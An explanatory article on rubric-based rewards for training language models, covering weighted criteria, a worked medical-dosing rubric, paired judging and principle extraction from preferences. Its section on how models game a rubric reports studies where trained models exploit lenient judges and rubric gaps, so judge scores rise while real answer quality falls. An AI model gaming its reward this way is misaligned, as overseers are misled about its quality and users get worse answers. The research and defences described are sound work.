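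Training makes such errors more harmful because it pushes the language model towards whatever earns a high score. Researchers have tested this by using a second, better reward model as a stand-in for true quality. *RubricArmor* (2026) recounts that training a language model to score ever higher on the first reward model eventually lowers its score on the second. Common remedies include averaging several reward models. Lambert describes a related mismatch, in which developers select reward models for how accurately they predict choices, although their goal is a good language model. When labellers disagree, pooling their choices also introduces the Borda problem.

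### A points table for every question

Developers have since gone back to explicit points, but in rubrics written for one question at a time. A rubric is a list of criteria, each with points, for grading an answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces rubrics to education and classifies them by how finely they divide quality. In the most fine-grained kind, each criterion is a yes-or-no question, such as whether the answer mentions a drug's side effects.

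Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write rubrics for 20,166 medical questions, with an average of 7.5 criteria each. The model worked from a reference answer and labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. Another language model, the judge, then decided which criteria an answer met. In one version of the method, the reward is

reward = Σ wₖcₖ / Σ wₖ,

where cₖ is 1 if the answer meets criterion k and 0 if not, and wₖ is the criterion's weight. Dividing by the total keeps every reward between 0 and 1, however long the rubric is.

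One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer is about 150 mEq, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The table shows a shortened version of the rubric, with the weights Gunjal and colleagues used for each label.

| Criterion | Label | Weight |
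|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula for the total requirement | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq in the first four hours | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | Important | 0.7 |
| Shows the steps leading to 780 mEq, then notes the lower dose | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | Important | 0.7 |
| Says that the blood values call for cautious treatment | Optional | 0.3 |
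| Avoids giving the full dose without mentioning the risk | Pitfall | 0.9 |

The weights add up to 5.3. An answer that says only "give 150 mEq over four hours" scores (1.0 + 0.9) / 5.3 = 0.36. An answer that does the arithmetic with the patient's values and recommends all 780 mEq scores (1.0 + 0.7) / 5.3 = 0.32, so the dangerous answer is only 0.04 below the safe one. The dangerous answer also meets half of the criterion about showing the steps. If the judge overlooks the other half, that answer gains another 0.7 and scores 0.45, which is higher than the safe answer.

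Even so, this is a much smaller problem than a table for all text. Seven yes-or-no criteria form only 128 bins, and the rubric can leave out everything that matters only for other questions. The writer can also put an interaction into a single line. The pitfall criterion, for example, counts the full dose as a fault only when the answer leaves out the risk. The whole medical collection has about 155,000 criteria, but nobody has to say how a correct dose compares with a correct rhyme. However, each new question needs a new rubric. Gunjal and colleagues also tried one list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, for every question, but it worked less well because it missed what each question required.

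The exact weights seem to matter little. In one test on HealthBench, a model scored 37.2% when trained with the labels and 38.8% when trained without them. Dawes found something similar when he replaced carefully chosen weights with equal ones. Overlapping criteria may do more harm. *CDRRM* (2026) reports that automatically written rubrics often repeat criteria and so count one concern twice, as in the choice of Denver's bullets. It proposes writing criteria by contrasting a chosen answer with a rejected one.

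Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, object to adding up the points because responses can earn the same total by meeting different criteria. They treat the criteria like exam questions, where the pattern of right and wrong answers is evidence of a candidate's ability, and questions that separate strong candidates from weak ones count for more. On hard medical and science criteria, this method gained 2.8 to 5.6 points over ordinary GRPO training. The method assumes all the criteria measure one underlying quality, which is doubtful when meeting one makes another harder to meet, as with completeness and brevity.

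*Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (Lan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) avoids fixed weights by training a model on one group of criteria at a time and choosing the next group based on the model's results. Models of four sizes, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, did better on HealthBench when trained this way than when trained on weighted sums.

### Rubrics against reward models

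Gunjal and colleagues report that rubrics improved HealthBench results by up to 31%, but the baseline was a judge that simply rated each answer from 1 to 10. Another experiment on HealthBench helps separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer.

| Basis of the reward | Without reference answers | With reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% | 31.7% |
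| Rating guided by a rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

A rubric alone helped about as much as a reference answer alone, and using both helped more. Rubrics written by clinicians gave 34.8%, about the same as rubrics the language model wrote with reference answers to work from. But none of these rewards came from a model trained on comparisons. HealthBench also grades answers by rubric, which may favour models trained with rubrics.

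*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) reports that checklists improved instruction-following models on every benchmark it used. The method combines points scores with pairwise comparisons by using checklist scores to pick the better answer in each pair, then training the model on the pairs. It takes a lot of compute because the judge was a model with 72 billion parameters.

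Jia and colleagues made the most direct comparison. In their system, OpenRS, a judge lists the differences between two answers and writes weighted criteria for that pair. The judge then rates the pair on each criterion from −2 (the first answer is much worse) to 2 (much better), and a program takes the weighted average. If accuracy has a weight of 3 and style a weight of 1, and the first answer is slightly less accurate but much better written, the average is (3 × −1 + 1 × 2) / 4 = −0.25, so the first answer loses.

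Researchers trained the same language model on the same data with three kinds of reward: an ordinary reward model, a rubric for judging answers one at a time, and the full system for judging them in pairs.

| Benchmark | Reward model | Rubric, one answer | Rubric, two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 82.3 | 82.7 | 83.0 |
| IFScale (following many at once) | 54.8 | 56.2 | 59.0 |
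| EQ-Bench (understanding emotions) | 82.2 | 81.6 | 81.2 |
| JudgeMark-v2 (judging writing) | 43.8 | 49.4 | 54.4 |
| Chinese SimpleQA (facts) | 78.9 | 77.2 | 79.1 |
| Average | 68.4 | 69.4 | 71.3 |

The full system beat the reward model by 2.9 points on average, but nearly three quarters of that gain came from JudgeMark-v2. On the other four benchmarks the average gain was 1 point, and on EQ-Bench the reward model did best. The judge in OpenRS had 235 billion parameters, so some of the gain may come from the judge's size.

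In another test, Jia and colleagues kept model size equal by building OpenRS on Qwen3-8B, an open language model, and comparing it with a version of Skywork-Reward-V2 built on the same model. OpenRS picked the benchmarks' preferred answer 82.6% of the time on average, against 77.6% for the reward model. It scored much higher on RM-Bench (92.4% to 82.6%) and on JudgeBench, which tests reasoning (89.5% to 73.4%). But it scored lower on RewardBench v2 (75.1% to 78.2%) and on a set of human preferences between chatbot answers in Chinese (73.5% to 76.4%). A version of the reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B averaged 84.3%, higher than OpenRS. The results favour rubrics for catching errors in polished answers, but not clearly for predicting what people like.

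OpenRS also used human comparisons, to improve its general instructions for writing criteria. An expert drafted the instructions, and a search program then edited them repeatedly, keeping changes that made the verdicts agree better with about 2,000 human choices. On RewardBench v2, the 235-billion-parameter judge scored 90.7% with the edited instructions and 85.4% with the draft. This editing took far fewer human choices than a reward model needs.

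### Judging one answer or two

The same large judge's verdicts matched the benchmarks 86.1% of the time when it judged answers singly and 89.4% when it judged them in pairs. The difference was largest on the Chinese preference set, at 6.1 points, and was only 0.7 points on JudgeBench. Shah and colleagues found a different pattern in people, who benefited least from comparing on the tasks closest to matters of taste.

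Paired judging suits GRPO, which uses only the differences within a group of answers. A judge that scores answers one at a time may give eight good answers nearly the same points, leaving the model little to learn from. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on long research reports, keeping the judge and the training data the same and changing only how judgments became rewards. In its tournaments, the judge picks the winners of small groups, the winners meet in the next round, and the program repeats the whole tournament several times. The table shows scores on a benchmark for research reports after two passes through the training data.

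| Source of the reward | Score |
|---|---|
| One overall rating for each answer | 32.1 |
| Rubric points for each answer | 41.2 |
| Rubric points, with each criterion rescaled separately | 50.7 |
| All pairs compared | 50.6 |
| Best tournament | 55.1 |

Pairwise comparison beat plain rubric scoring by more than nine points, but rescaling each criterion within the group closed the gap. This suggests that much of the disadvantage of judging answers one at a time came from how the criterion scores were combined. A criterion on which the answers vary widely can outweigh one on which they vary little, which is the range problem that swing weighting addresses.

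The best tournament's score overstates the typical benefit of tournaments. Yang and colleagues tried ten tournament designs, which scored from 46.0 to 55.1 and averaged 51.8, only about a point above the best alternative. The same judge model provided the rewards and graded the final reports, so some of the gains may be specific to that judge.

Judges have biases that a language model can exploit in either format, such as favouring long answers. In pairs, a judge may also favour whichever answer comes first, so Jia and colleagues have the judge compare each benchmark pair in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as a tie. Paired rewards also make decline harder to notice, because if all the answers in a group get worse together, some still win and the average reward stays about the same. Yang and colleagues therefore relied on an outside benchmark to check whether training was working.

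### How models game a rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways a model can score well without answering well. The judge may give credit for criteria the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something important.

To measure the errors of judge models, researchers trained a small language model on medical and science questions and had three stronger models check the credit its answers had recently started to earn on each criterion. With a cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini, all three checkers rejected 39% of this new credit early in medical training and 65% later. With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. On HealthBench, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, although the scores GPT-4o-mini gave it kept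 rising.

Both judges made much the same kinds of errors. In 36% of the errors, the judge gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion with several parts, as in the bicarbonate example. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer only implied, and in 29% it accepted something related but not specific enough. Writers can prevent some errors of the first kind by splitting a compound criterion into separate lines, though an answer could then earn points for half of something that is useful only as a whole.

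A better judge does not help with what the rubric leaves out. After medical training with the better judge, the three checkers preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. They also rated the answers without the rubric on scales from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
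| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 8.6% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. Although it is easy to list the facts that a good answer contains, nobody can list every false or irrelevant sentence that a bad one might add. During training, the share of "include this" criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and restraint criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. With those weights, the total score rises by about 13 points even though the answers do slightly worse on correctness and restraint. The trade-offs among the listed criteria are explicit in a rubric, but qualities it omits have no effect on the score.

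Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training set-up only once and found a correlation without establishing causation. Their final conclusion also relies on language models' judgments, which may undervalue thorough answers. But those judgments reversed when the models were given the rubric, so the rubric clearly rewarded something other than what the models otherwise judged to be good.

Several groups are working on defences. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a judge known biases to see when a model starts to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random subset of the criteria at every training step, so that the model can rely less on any one criterion for points. It also has a second, stronger judge grade the answers, and tracks the share of criteria that the first judge accepts and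 the second rejects. *RubricArmor* repairs the rubrics before training starts. Only this last approach addresses the gaps that Mahmoud and colleagues found, because dropping criteria at random cannot supply missing ones.

### Getting principles out of choices

Written criteria can also come from comparisons that people have already made. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) treats this as a compression problem. A language model reads pairs of answers with people's choices and proposes a list of principles, called a constitution, that would explain them. If the list is good, another model that reads only the principles should be able to reproduce the choices.

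In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) tested the method on three sets of choices between chatbot answers, using lists of up to 30 principles. A language model that applied the principles matched 64.5% of choices it had not seen. A majority vote among the principles, which amounts to an additive score with equal weights, matched 60.7%. The two procedures used the same principles but agreed on only 73% of pairs.

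The disagreement arises because a list of principles doesn't specify how to resolve conflicts between them. If one principle favours accuracy and another brevity, the language model decides which matters more by its own standards, which aren't in the list. The wording of the principles is also ambiguous. When two different models both considered a principle relevant to a pair of answers, they agreed on which answer it favoured 72% of the time. When one model was asked twice, it made the same choice 81% of the time.

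Clifford and colleagues then discarded weak principles and rewrote vague ones, using examples where the principles had failed. This raised the agreement between the two procedures to 78%. The majority vote now matched 64.6% of people's choices, almost as many as the language model's 65.5%. A strict order, which uses only the most accurate relevant principle for each choice, did worse at 62.5%, and more elaborate rules fitted to the data did no better than the vote. Weighting the principles equally once again lost little accuracy, and anyone can check the result of a vote. But the best of these methods still failed to match about a third of people's choices. Some of those choices may be inconsistent, in which case no method could match them all.

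Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic ICAI*, try to recover more of the reasoning behind people's choices by having simulated people with different outlooks debate each pair before a model writes the principles. On creative writing and similar tasks, the resulting lists of principles predicted choices better on average than earlier methods, and language models preferred them. The debate may well produce better explanations, but the people who made the choices took no part in it, so the explanations are guesses about them.

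### The reasons behind a choice

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* raises the more basic objection that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so a preference leaves out most of what went into it. One labeller may reject an answer because it is false and another because it is rude, but the data record the same choice. The data therefore don't show which fault a reward model should penalise in the next answer. The paper also objects that developers often ask labellers which answer better meets one norm, such as harmlessness, and then treat the reply as the labeller's overall preference.

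One remedy is to ask people for their reasons. *Beyond Preferences* (2026), a separate study despite the similar title, compared principles based on people's stated reasons with principles inferred from choices alone. Participants strongly preferred the list based on stated reasons when they saw each list as a whole. When they rated the 20 principles one at a time, they showed no significant preference for either list's principles, and models trained on the two lists performed about equally well on benchmarks. People may care about how a set of principles fits together, which ratings of single principles cannot capture. The benchmarks also may not measure what people liked about the list they preferred.

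*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* would go further and limit learned rewards to narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value against another. For a general assistant, it proposes standards that suit the assistant's role and that the people affected have negotiated. Rubrics are a step in that direction, because they state reasons that people can dispute. But a weighted sum still sets a rate at which one reason can be traded for another. The bicarbonate rubric gives a safe dose a weight of 1.0 and correct use of the patient's details a weight of 0.7, although few doctors would accept any trade between the two.

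A negotiated standard could instead require an answer to give a safe dose before it earns any points. OpenRS already allows such requirements for things a program can check, such as an answer's length or format. Whether a dose is safe for a particular patient is harder to check, and a judge model that makes the mistakes Mahmoud and colleagues found would sometimes pass a dangerous answer.
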